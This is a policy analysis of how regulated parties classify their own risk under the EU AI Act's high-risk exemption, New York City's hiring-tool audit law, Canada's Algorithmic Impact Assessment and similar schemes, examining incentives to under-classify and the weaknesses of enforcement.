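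When the inspector general examined sites individually, 36% of those on intermittent schedules had significantly worse air on days outside their schedule, compared with 4% of daily sites. Correcting for the gap would have moved 18% of the affected sites from meeting the standard to failing it. The inspector general stressed that the results did not show malicious behaviour at any particular site.

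Officials can also switch a monitor off outside the schedule. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) test for this by using local governments' own air-quality alerts to identify the days when they expected bad air. A preliminary EPA analysis, summarised by the EPA Office of Inspector General, found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites were offline disproportionately often on high-pollution days. Breakdowns could explain some of these cases.

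A back-check on the same day would not detect the gaming that Zou describes, because the monitors' readings were correct. The regulator would need measurements from days the polluter did not expect it to check. The EPA has agreed to use other pollution data to screen for suspicious sites, and to give the intermittent schedule only to monitoring agencies and their laboratories. That should make it harder for factories to plan around the monitors, but state and local governments run many of those agencies and will still know the dates.

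## The EU AI Act's exemption from high-risk status

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts systems that would otherwise be high-risk if they perform only certain minor tasks. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, which the law firm Freshfields calls a power to "self-declare". The provider doesn't need an auditor or an official's approval, whereas the polluting plants in Gujarat had to hire an auditor, though they chose which one.

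### Two routes into the high-risk tier

Article 6(1) covers products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as lifts and many medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product of this kind or a safety component of one. Article 6(2) covers systems that the provider intends for a use listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

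The list covers only named uses within each area. In employment, it includes software that filters job applications but not software that promotes a company as a good place to work without advertising a vacancy. The European Commission describes the list as exhaustive in its draft guidelines of May 2026.

The exemption is available only for systems listed in Annex III. The maker of an AI safety component for a lift cannot use it, however minor the component's task.

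### Four grounds for exemption

A provider can exempt a listed system if its intended task fits one of four descriptions:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed, such as flagging contradictions in a finished report
- detecting patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
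- preparing for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions that a benefits officer will need

Legislators assumed that a system meeting any of the four grounds for exemption does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider does not have to show separately that the system is harmless. But the European Commission reads the grounds narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

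Its examples show that a small change in what a system does can disqualify it from the exemption. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders can qualify, but not if it also labels some of them "less useful". Software that improves finished work can make a decision clearer, but not propose a substantially different one. A preparatory tool can give an official general information, but it loses the exemption if it makes a recommendation about the particular case.

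Adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system from high-risk status. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a tool that scores job applicants remains high-risk even if a recruiter must approve every score.

An authority could check many of these distinctions by using the product. Others are harder to judge because a provider has to classify its system before selling it, when it may not know whether customers will treat the output as background information or simply follow it.

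### The bar on profiling

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if one of the four grounds applies. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work.

The European Commission gives two examples of software that checks hiring decisions for inconsistency. One analyses anonymised records of completed decisions and can be exempt. The other also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews, so it is high-risk. Merely grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no judgement or prediction about them.

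Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption, which excludes most software that scores people, but the provider also judges whether its system does any profiling. The EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, mapped those institutions' potential Annex III systems and found little reported profiling. The reports may be accurate, but they are weak evidence because an institution that reports profiling gives up any chance of an exemption for that system.

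### Documents and registration

Before selling an exempted system, the provider must write an assessment. According to the European Commission, the assessment should describe the system's purpose and explain why the system has a listed use, which ground for exemption applies, and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider keeps it and shows it to an authority on request. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, which the Commission encourages prospective customers to check.

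In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop this registration, but Parliament and the national governments kept it in a shorter form. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law of 8 July, calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". A provider must still state which ground it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system.

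Leaving the reasons out of the registration saves providers little work, since they must still write them in the assessment. The omission affects outsiders more, because a journalist or competitor who finds a CV-sorting product registered as a "narrow procedural task" cannot see why the provider thinks it is one. Only an authority can demand the explanation.

A larger gap is that the duties to document and register apply only to providers that accept their system has a use listed in Annex III. The European Commission puts a tool that flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements outside the list. A similar tool that drafts job descriptions from a recruiter's specifications can be on the list but exempt, so it has to be publicly registered while the first does not.

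A provider that wants to avoid attention therefore has a reason to claim that its system is not on the list at all. Gujarat's audits had the same weakness, since many plants filed no audit and said the rules did not apply to them.

### When an authority disagrees

Under Article 80, a national market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think an exempted system is high-risk evaluates it. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the high-risk rules by a deadline. It can fine a provider that misses the deadline or that misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

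A provider that makes an honest mistake and corrects it on time therefore pays no fine for the misclassification. This is fair, given how difficult the rules are. But a provider that can pass off a deliberate misclassification as a mistake also pays nothing, so, like the Norwegian importers who expected a warning first, it has little to lose by waiting.

The written assessment makes this excuse harder to use, because it records what the provider claimed before the sale. If the assessment leaves out a ranking function the provider was advertising at the time, the authority has good evidence of intent.

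Even when an authority can prove intent, the maximum fine may be too low to deter a small firm. For a provider with a turnover of €5 million, the maximum is €150,000. If compliance costs €300,000, as in the earlier example, and a provider that is caught must pay for it as well as the fine, under-classifying is cheaper on average unless the chance of detection exceeds 67%.

The European Parliament and Council extended the lower cap to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a medium-sized firm. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine falls from €15 million to €3 million. If compliance again costs €300,000, the break-even chance of detection rises from about 2% to 9%.

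The same law strengthens enforcement for some systems by giving responsibility to the AI Office, a body within the Commission. The office oversees most systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider or another company in its group developed. It can inspect a company's premises and order the company to give it access to a system and explain how the system works. If the company refuses, the office can impose penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. These powers let the office check a system directly instead of relying on the provider's description.

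### New dates and an incentive to launch early

The amending law also postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's research service reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

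Systems already on the market when the duties begin do not have to comply until their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that a single unit sold before the duties begin exempts every later unit of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

A provider with a high-risk product therefore has a reason to launch it by November 2027. Launches may bunch before that date, as solar farms bunched below 50 MW. The advantage may not last, because providers update software often. To keep it, they have a reason to describe each update as minor.

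### The new definition of a safety component

Practitioners who tested an online classification questionnaire had trouble with the term "safety component". Legislators have since accepted that the old definition was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or performance does not count. The European Parliament and Council state that the provider determines the intended purpose.

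A component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the provider says it is for. Without this rule, the definition would be easy to exploit. Suppose a company sells software that shortens waiting times for lifts and describes its purpose as efficiency. If a fault could make a lift move with its doors open, the software is still a safety component. The provider's description determines whether a component qualifies only when failure would be harmless, and an engineer can test whether it would be.

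### Purpose, marketing and disclaimers

For Annex III systems, the provider's stated purpose matters more. The European Commission considers the instructions, technical documentation, contracts and advertising together to determine that purpose. A company cannot advertise its chatbot with a video of a manager choosing between job applicants and then rely on a clause in its terms of service that forbids use in hiring.

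The draft is stricter still with general-purpose products. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. This is most likely when the system is capable of those uses and customers can be expected to try them. To stay out of the high-risk tier, the provider has to set clear, concrete limits in all its materials.

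A genuine limit on a system's use can shift responsibility to the customer. If an employer takes a general chatbot that is not high-risk and adapts it to rank applicants, the employer can become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's developer must then normally give the employer documentation and technical access. Under the 2026 amendments, the developer is exempt from this duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Developers therefore have good reason to write such restrictions even if they expect customers to ignore them.

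As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have adopted the final guidelines. The legal deadline was 2 February, according to datalawgy in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, but the draft appeared only on 19 May. The public consultation closed on 23 July, and the compliance firm Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not be binding, but market surveillance authorities will probably start from them, and a provider that departs from them would need to explain why.

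### A hiring tool in three modules

Suppose a company sells recruitment software with three modules. The first puts the contents of CVs into a searchable database, the second ranks applicants, and the third summarizes each applicant. The European Commission's many examples from hiring suggest how it would classify each module if the company sold it alone.

| Module | Could be exempt or off the list | High-risk |
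|---|---|---|
| Search | Puts CV details into fixed fields that recruiters can search | Finds candidates online and produces a shortlist |
| Ranking | No version | Scores applicants or names the top five |
| Summary | Presents employment history without judging it | Describes how well the applicant fits the job |

The search module is hard to classify because its status depends on how it orders results. If it lists applicants alphabetically, it makes no judgement about them, but if it lists the best matches first, it is ranking them. Even the Commission's draft is inconsistent about the exempt version, calling it a narrow procedural task but citing the provision for preparatory tasks.

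The draft has no example of an AI-written summary, so the classification in the table is an inference. The Commission counts any qualitative judgement of an applicant's suitability as evaluation. A summary that mentions a career gap but omits a relevant qualification could influence a recruiter as much as a low score, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

If the company sells the search, summary and ranking modules together, the Commission would treat them as a single high-risk system because they jointly influence decisions about applicants. The company could not exempt the search and summary modules, even if they would be exempt on their own. The rule also covers AI agents that work together through linked actions.

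The rule makes sense because the ranking module uses the fields that the search module fills in. If the search module misreads a period of parental leave as unemployment, the applicant may get a lower score even though the ranking module worked correctly. A provider that tested only the ranking module would miss the error.

A scheduling module that arranges interviews after the recruiter has chosen the applicants does not affect the choice, so it can remain exempt if it is separable from the rest of the system. The company could also change the product itself by removing the ranking module. If the search results then appear in a neutral order and the summaries contain no judgements, the remaining product may well qualify for the exemption.

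The rule depends on what the components do together, whereas the court tests for split building projects also consider who owns the sites. This makes the rule harder to evade by putting each module in a different subsidiary. It is less clear who must comply if an employer buys the search module from one company and the ranking module from another, then connects them. The sellers may not have intended the combination, and the employer may not realise it has created a high-risk system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes between companies.

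Separate registrations might not show an authority that the modules work together, and a module would not appear in the database if its provider considered it outside the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### How often the right tier is unclear

The best-known evidence on how many systems are difficult to classify comes from a 2023 study by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes business use of AI. The study rated 40% of company systems as unclear. AgentScout's *EU AI Act Countdown* (2026) gives the same figure and a total of 106 systems, so about 19 were high-risk, 45 low-risk and 42 unclear. The true high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on how many of the unclear systems are high-risk.

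AgentScout lists recruitment and credit scoring systems as high-risk and customer service chatbots as low-risk. The unclear group includes software for evaluating employees' performance and systems that might count as critical infrastructure.

The 40% figure is a poor guide to the present law. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the analysis did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption. Most of the systems came from industry, and the sample leaned towards Germany and the rest of the EU. Some cases were unclear only because the researchers lacked details that a provider would have about its own product. The Commission's examples should resolve other unclear cases, but the exemption has raised new questions about what counts as preparatory or procedural.

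The newer study of 628 German start-ups left only 11% of firms unresolved. This does not mean that classification has become four times easier, because the reviewers started from a language model tool's labels. Experts who see the same suggested answer tend to agree more often than experts who work alone.

A better test would give several experts the same systems and compare their independent answers. The small 2023 experiment described earlier did this, but it used a draft of the Act. No comparable test of the final exemption appears to exist.

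Patrick Sullivan of the compliance company A-LIGN predicts in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* that most providers will misapply Article 6(3). A-LIGN sells help with such problems, so it has an interest in saying this, but the evidence on honest error is consistent with his prediction.

### Too many high-risk systems, or too few

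Businesses complain that the rules will classify too many products as high-risk. Modulos, a company that sells AI compliance software, argues that the Commission's draft makes the high-risk tier wider than the text of Annex III first suggests. One of its examples is educational software that tracks learners' progress. The draft presumes that this software involves profiling, which largely excludes it from the exemption.

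Defenders of the exemption usually reply that the list of high-risk uses is closed and that the exemption removes minor tools from it. Modulos itself accepts that many support tools remain outside the high-risk tier. In hiring, for example, the European Commission would exempt software that confirms a lawyer's bar membership, schedules interviews or acknowledges applications.

This reply does not answer the complaint about general-purpose products. A small company that sells a writing assistant may never have thought about recruitment, yet its product could be classified as high-risk because it can assess a CV and the company did not exclude that use. The company can avoid this by listing excluded uses in all its materials. But if every company does so, authorities will have thousands of nearly identical disclaimers and will still have to find out which ones match how people use the products.

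The 118 civil society organisations that opposed the exemption during the negotiations objected to letting companies decide whether the law applied to them. Defenders of the final text can point to its safeguards: systems that profile people cannot use the exemption, and providers face a written assessment, a public register and fines. The Commission also reads the exemption narrowly, which leaves providers less room to use it than the organisations feared.

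These safeguards work better against careless providers than against dishonest ones. A careless provider that has to write down why its system does not profile anyone may notice that it does. But a dishonest provider can claim that its system is not on the list of high-risk uses, and then write no assessment and register nothing. The authority must then find the system through a complaint or its own investigation.

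There is no enforcement record yet to settle the dispute, because no provider has had to claim an exemption and no authority has had to challenge one. Once the rules apply, the database will show how many exemptions providers claim and on which grounds, but not how many of those claims are wrong or how many providers failed to register when they should have.

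## New York City's hiring law, where employers decide whether they are covered

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have some of their hiring software audited for bias, and each employer decides whether its own software is covered. The law in effect has two tiers, covered and exempt, and an employer that wrongly treats covered software as exempt has put it in too low a tier.

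### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools". These use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, ranking, category or recommendation about a person, and they "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in screening people for jobs or promotions.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one to get an "impact ratio". If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The auditor must not have helped build or sell the tool, and must have no financial stake in the employer or the vendor. But the employer hires the auditor, as Gujarat's plants hired theirs before the reform.

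The employer must post a summary of the results on its website before it uses the tool. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice, which it can give on its website, in the job advertisement, or by post or email. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a figure of 0.5 and keep using the tool. But American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the main early study of the law, points out that publishing a low ratio may provide evidence to a federal investigator or an applicant's lawyer.

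### How much the score counts

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined "substantially assist or replace" in a 2023 rule. A tool is covered if the employer does any of these things:

- relies on its output alone
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion
- uses its output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement

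Suppose two companies license the same software and combine its score with an interview. The first company gives the score 60% of the weight, so it needs an audit. The second doesn't need one, because it weights the two equally and the score does not outweigh the interview. Any bias in the software is the same at both companies. The first company could escape the audit by changing two numbers in a spreadsheet, and no outsider would see the change. Many recruiters don't use numerical weights at all, and a manager who glances at a score before reading a CV may not know how much it affected the decision.

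In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), the journalist Hilke Schellmann says many employers avoid the law by claiming some human involvement in hiring. The rule does not allow this. In one of its examples, an employer that uses a tool only to screen CVs and schedule interviews needs an audit, even though the tool does not make the final decision. An employer that cites human involvement may therefore be wrong, but nobody has to approve its reasoning.

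The employer must also judge a technical question, because the rule covers only software in which a computer at least partly determined which inputs to use and how much weight to give each one. Most employers lease their tools, and Wright and colleagues note that employers and their auditors usually cannot see how the vendor built them.

An employer that decides New York City's law does not cover it has nothing to file, post or explain, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has wrongly exempted its software or has no hiring software. The EU will at least require providers to register the systems they exempt.

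### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues wanted to know what a determined job seeker could find out. They began with 568 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell University graduates, and removed those with no presence near New York. From the remaining 511, they drew a random sample of 391. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

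Eighteen of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit and 12 (about 4%) had posted a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a form that complied with the law as the researchers understood it.

These percentages may be too high for employers in general. Before drawing the sample, the researchers added employers from a pilot study that had already found audits from 14 employers, so they probably knew about some of the 18 in advance. The sample also leans toward professional jobs and may not reflect shops or warehouses.

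The number of public audits later grew, but not by much. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every report they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits.

### Why a missing audit is not a violation

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider can establish neither compliance nor a violation, and they reject the conclusion that the search shows 95% of employers broke the law. They give seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The right-hand column applies the city's rule to each.

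| Possible reason | Would the employer be breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no hiring tool | No |
| It decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It has not heard of the law | Yes, if its tool is covered |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It had an audit done but is withholding it | Yes, if it is using the tool |
| It sent its notice by email or post | Not over the notice, but the audit summary must be online |
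| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Probably, since the rule requires a conspicuous place |

No reliable count exists of employers that use covered tools, so the researchers could not calculate a rate of under-classification. They could report only how many employers had visibly complied.

They also emailed the employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audits that the students had missed, which shows how hard the documents were to find. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. The 23 may all have been right, but their replies show that employers used their power to decide whether the law covered them. The 26 that replied are a small, self-selected group out of several hundred employers.

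The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Before the student search began, one employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. The published ratios could all be accurate, unlike the invented readings in Gujarat, and still mislead if employers with bad results kept them private.

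### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits.

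Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. (Their employer, DCI, advises companies on the law, so it benefits if those companies expect tougher enforcement.) The department had a formal workbook for these reviews but had not used it, and had not consulted the city's technology office.

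The 17 possible violations are unconfirmed, and one company could account for several, so fewer than 17 of the 32 companies may have broken the law. More importantly, the department took these companies from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, so they had already accepted that the law covered them. The comparison is good evidence that the city checked declared tools badly, but it doesn't show how many employers wrongly left theirs undeclared.

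The city relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. To test the system, the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general helpline, with complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. City staff failed to record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools, and the instructions for complaining online were unclear.

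A low number of complaints is almost no evidence that employers are complying. The department told Columbia News Service in September 2024 that it had received none. Better call handling would only partly fix this, because rejected applicants often do not know that software assessed them. Employers are supposed to notify them, but an employer that treats its tool as exempt does not send a notice.

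### Changes at the city agency

In its response to the Comptroller, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. The claim about non-compliance is weak, because the department had reviewed only companies with published audits and had rarely searched for others. Wright and colleagues had believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and seldom used it.

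The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better tracking, technical help with audit reviews, and monitoring of whether employers renew their audits each year. It also agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, which could be valuable because an investigator who watches a recruiter work can see whether anyone reads the applications the software ranks last.

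But the department declined to study why so few people complain or set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also would not commit to investigating all the possible violations the Comptroller found. DLA Piper still expects stricter enforcement, but the department rejected the recommendations most likely to uncover employers that had wrongly exempted themselves.

The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, and the mayor has increased its budget and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). It now has a research and analytics division, and algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. In a speech in autumn 2026, Levine emphasised using existing laws against harmful AI, The Chief reports in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation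 and protections*. The extra staff weaken the argument that the department lacks the resources to look for violations. It is unclear whether the department will now look for undeclared hiring tools.

### Avoidance, doubt, abandoned tools or weak enforcement

Some employers did change what they use, though the replies to Wright and colleagues include only one clear example, a company that kept its tools out of New York hiring. An employer that keeps its software but actually gives the score less weight is also obeying the law. This may be good if the software was biased, but it may also be bad, because the law doesn't require a bias audit of the human recruiters who take over.

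Some employers also seem to have been honestly unsure whether the law covered them. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered. An employer trying to avoid the law would have had little reason to publish the audit, so this looks like caution, and perhaps over-classification. Other employers posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools, apparently believing that this exempted them. The rule does not exempt them on that ground, but an employer that knew this could have posted the same statement, so these statements may not reflect an honest mistake.

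The best evidence of deliberate avoidance comes from interviews with auditors whose clients paid for audits and then kept them private. These clients cannot easily claim they were confused about whether the law applied, since the auditors regarded their tools as covered. But this evidence covers only employers that commissioned an audit, and interviews cannot establish how common such withholding is. No comparable evidence exists on employers that deliberately called a covered tool exempt.

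Weak enforcement is well documented and compatible with the other explanations, since it lowers the expected penalty for avoidance and leaves honest mistakes uncorrected. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for a year of daily violations at $547,500. If an audit cost $20,000 (an illustrative figure), the break-even chance of detection under the earlier formula would be 3.5%. If publishing the results would also expose the employer to $200,000 in expected legal costs, the break-even chance would rise to about 29%. The penalty could therefore deter many employers if they thought detection was at all likely, but those with the most biased tools would need much closer supervision.

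The available evidence therefore shows that each of these things happened or probably happened, but not which one applies to each silent employer. To find out, an investigator would need to know which software each employer has and how its recruiters use the output.

Wright and colleagues would take most of the decision away from employers. They suggest covering any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result, and requiring every employer to post its audits in a shared public repository. An authority could then examine the software to determine whether the law covers it, and both companies in the earlier example would need an audit. The change would also burden employers that barely look at the score and remove an incentive to rely on it less.

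## Canada's scored questionnaire and other agencies that rate their own AI

New York's employers judge for themselves how much weight they give a hiring score, and that judgement largely determines whether the law covers their software. Canadian federal departments make dozens of smaller judgements instead. Before a department uses software to make or support decisions about people or businesses, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns points to the department's answers and uses them to place the software in one of four levels. The department still classifies its own software, because it supplies every answer, but a fixed formula combines the answers.

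### How answers become points

The current version has 65 questions about risk, grouped into six areas, and 41 about mitigation (the department's steps to reduce the risk), according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
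| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The points add up to a raw score out of 169. A score of up to 25% of the maximum puts a system at Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% at Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% at Level III (high), and more than 75% at Level IV (very high).

The senior official in charge of the programme is responsible for the answers, and the Secretariat advises using a team that includes technical, legal and policy staff. The team completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publishes the final results. It must update them if the system's functions change.

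If nobody knows the answer to a question, the team must select the option with the fewest points. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but lenient for risk questions, because it can lower the score of a system that the team does not understand. Suppose full answers would give a system 92 points, or 54%, which is Level III. If the team cannot answer risk questions worth eight of those points, the score falls to 84, just under 50%, and the system drops to Level II. A department that buys software from a secretive vendor could therefore get a lower level than one that built the same software itself.

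### Duties at each level

The table shows some of the duties in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended. The deputy head is a department's most senior official.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
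| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |

A department can also satisfy the peer review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. At Level II and above, it must tell people that software is involved in the decision.

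The boundary between Levels II and III matters most to someone applying for a benefit, because at Levels I and II software can refuse the application without any person looking at it.

### The discount for mitigation

A department can lower its score through its mitigation answers, which are worth up to 77 points. If it earns at least 80% of those points (62 or more), the Secretariat deducts 15% from its raw score. Otherwise, its final score is the same as its raw score.

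A system with 98 risk points, or 58% of the maximum, stays at Level III if it has 61 mitigation points. With 62, it qualifies for a deduction. If the deduction means 15% of the raw score, its risk points fall to 83.3, or 49.3% of the maximum, which is Level II. (If it means 15 percentage points, the score falls to 43%.) One extra mitigation point therefore removes the requirements for a human decision-maker and the deputy head's approval. If the deduction is 15% of the raw score, the same can happen to any system with a raw score between 51% and about 58.8%, and a system between 76% and about 88% can drop from Level IV to Level III.

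The discount is defensible because a system with good audit trails, a working appeal process and clean data is less dangerous than one without them, and departments should have a reason to add these safeguards. But the discount can exempt a department from one safeguard because it has others, even when they serve different purposes. For example, an audit trail helps an official reconstruct a wrongful refusal, but a human decision-maker might have prevented it.

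The discount is also easy to aim for. The online questionnaire displays the score and level, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* invites departments to use it as many times as they need. This helps an honest team find out early which design choices add risk, but it also shows a team that is one point short which answer to reconsider, much as a solar developer could see that 49.9 MW was low enough. Because departments publish their results, researchers could check whether scores bunch just below 51% and at 62 mitigation points.

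### What outsiders can check

Publication gives outsiders more information than they have in New York. A journalist or an applicant's lawyer can compare a Canadian department's answers with what the system does.

One example in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* is software that helps manage the workload of employment insurance claims. It scored 30 risk points and was rated Level I. Thirty points is 18% of the current maximum and 24% of the 126 points available in an older version of the questionnaire, so the software would be Level I on either scale. The department had no duty to arrange a peer review or to tell claimants about the software. Level I may well be right, since the software affects the order in which officers handle files, but a claimant who waits longer for money might disagree that the impact is small.

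No one appears to have published a count of the systems that should have an assessment but lack one, or of the completed assessments at each of the four levels. Even a simple tally would be hard to interpret, because the Secretariat keeps revising the questionnaire. The older version had 51 risk questions and gave no points for the "system" area, which is now worth 17. World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the officials in charge describe the assessment as a work in progress.

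Outside checking is limited. Peer review begins at Level II, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, so a system wrongly placed at Level I will not get a review. The department also selects its own reviewers, as Gujarat's plants selected their auditors. The government is aware of some of these problems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists peer review and the timing of publication under "Challenges & Risks".

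### How a total can hide one serious risk

Even honest answers can produce too low a level, because the formula adds points from very different questions. A system with the maximum score for both its decision and its impact on people, and no other points, would have 60 points out of 169, or about 36%. That would put it at Level II, "moderate", even though it could have the irreversible and perpetual effects that the directive says Level IV decisions often have. To reach Level III, it would need another 27 points from questions about the project, the software and its data.

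A real system would probably get some of those points, since software that makes serious decisions about people usually processes their personal data. The extreme case is therefore unlikely, but a milder version could well occur, because low scores on routine questions offset a high score on an important one. The more routine questions there are, the more they can offset.

The alternative is to let the highest single score set the tier. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) propose this in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* for organisations that build their own AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act with some independence. The organisation scores its agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, including how much it can do unsupervised, how sensitive its data is and whether anyone can undo its actions.

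Suppose an agent scores 1 on eleven dimensions and 3 on reversibility, because it can permanently delete customers' records. Its average is 1.17 (14 divided by 12), below the 1.5 at which the framework would call an agent medium-risk. But under ARC any single 3 makes an agent high-risk, so the organisation has to apply the strictest controls, such as validation by a third party. An agent that operates with full autonomy is also high-risk, and a group of agents takes the tier of its riskiest member.

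Liu and colleagues keep the average to help separate low-risk agents from medium-risk ones, but under their published rules it has no effect, and in practice the highest score determines the tier. An agent can be low-risk only if every score is 1, in which case the average is also 1. A single 2 makes it medium-risk, whatever the average.

This rule classifies too many agents as high-risk. An assistant that only reads public documents and gives advice would still be high-risk if it had long-term memory, because that earns a 3 for persistence. If each of the twelve dimensions had an independent 10% chance of a 3, about 72% of agents would be high-risk. The true share would be lower because high scores tend to occur together, but an organisation can't use a tier that contains most agents to decide where to concentrate its efforts. Liu and colleagues illustrate the framework with an example but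 do not report testing how consistently different people score the same agent.

A rule based on the highest score also changes how a dishonest assessor would lower a system's level. Under Canada's questionnaire, a team can adjust several answers slightly, and each may look defensible. Under ARC, it has to change every 3 to a 2. That is a larger lie, though it may involve only one answer, and an auditor at least knows which answers to examine.

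The two methods can be combined. Canada could keep its total score but set a minimum of Level III for any system that might do severe or irreversible harm. The EU's ban on exempting systems that profile people works similarly.

### American agencies and the "principal basis" test

Each US federal agency lists its uses of AI in a public inventory and decides, without calculating a score, whether each use is "high-impact". A 2025 memorandum by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defines the term. As the National Law Review summarises it, a use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety or privacy. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess and monitor their effects, and offer a way to appeal.

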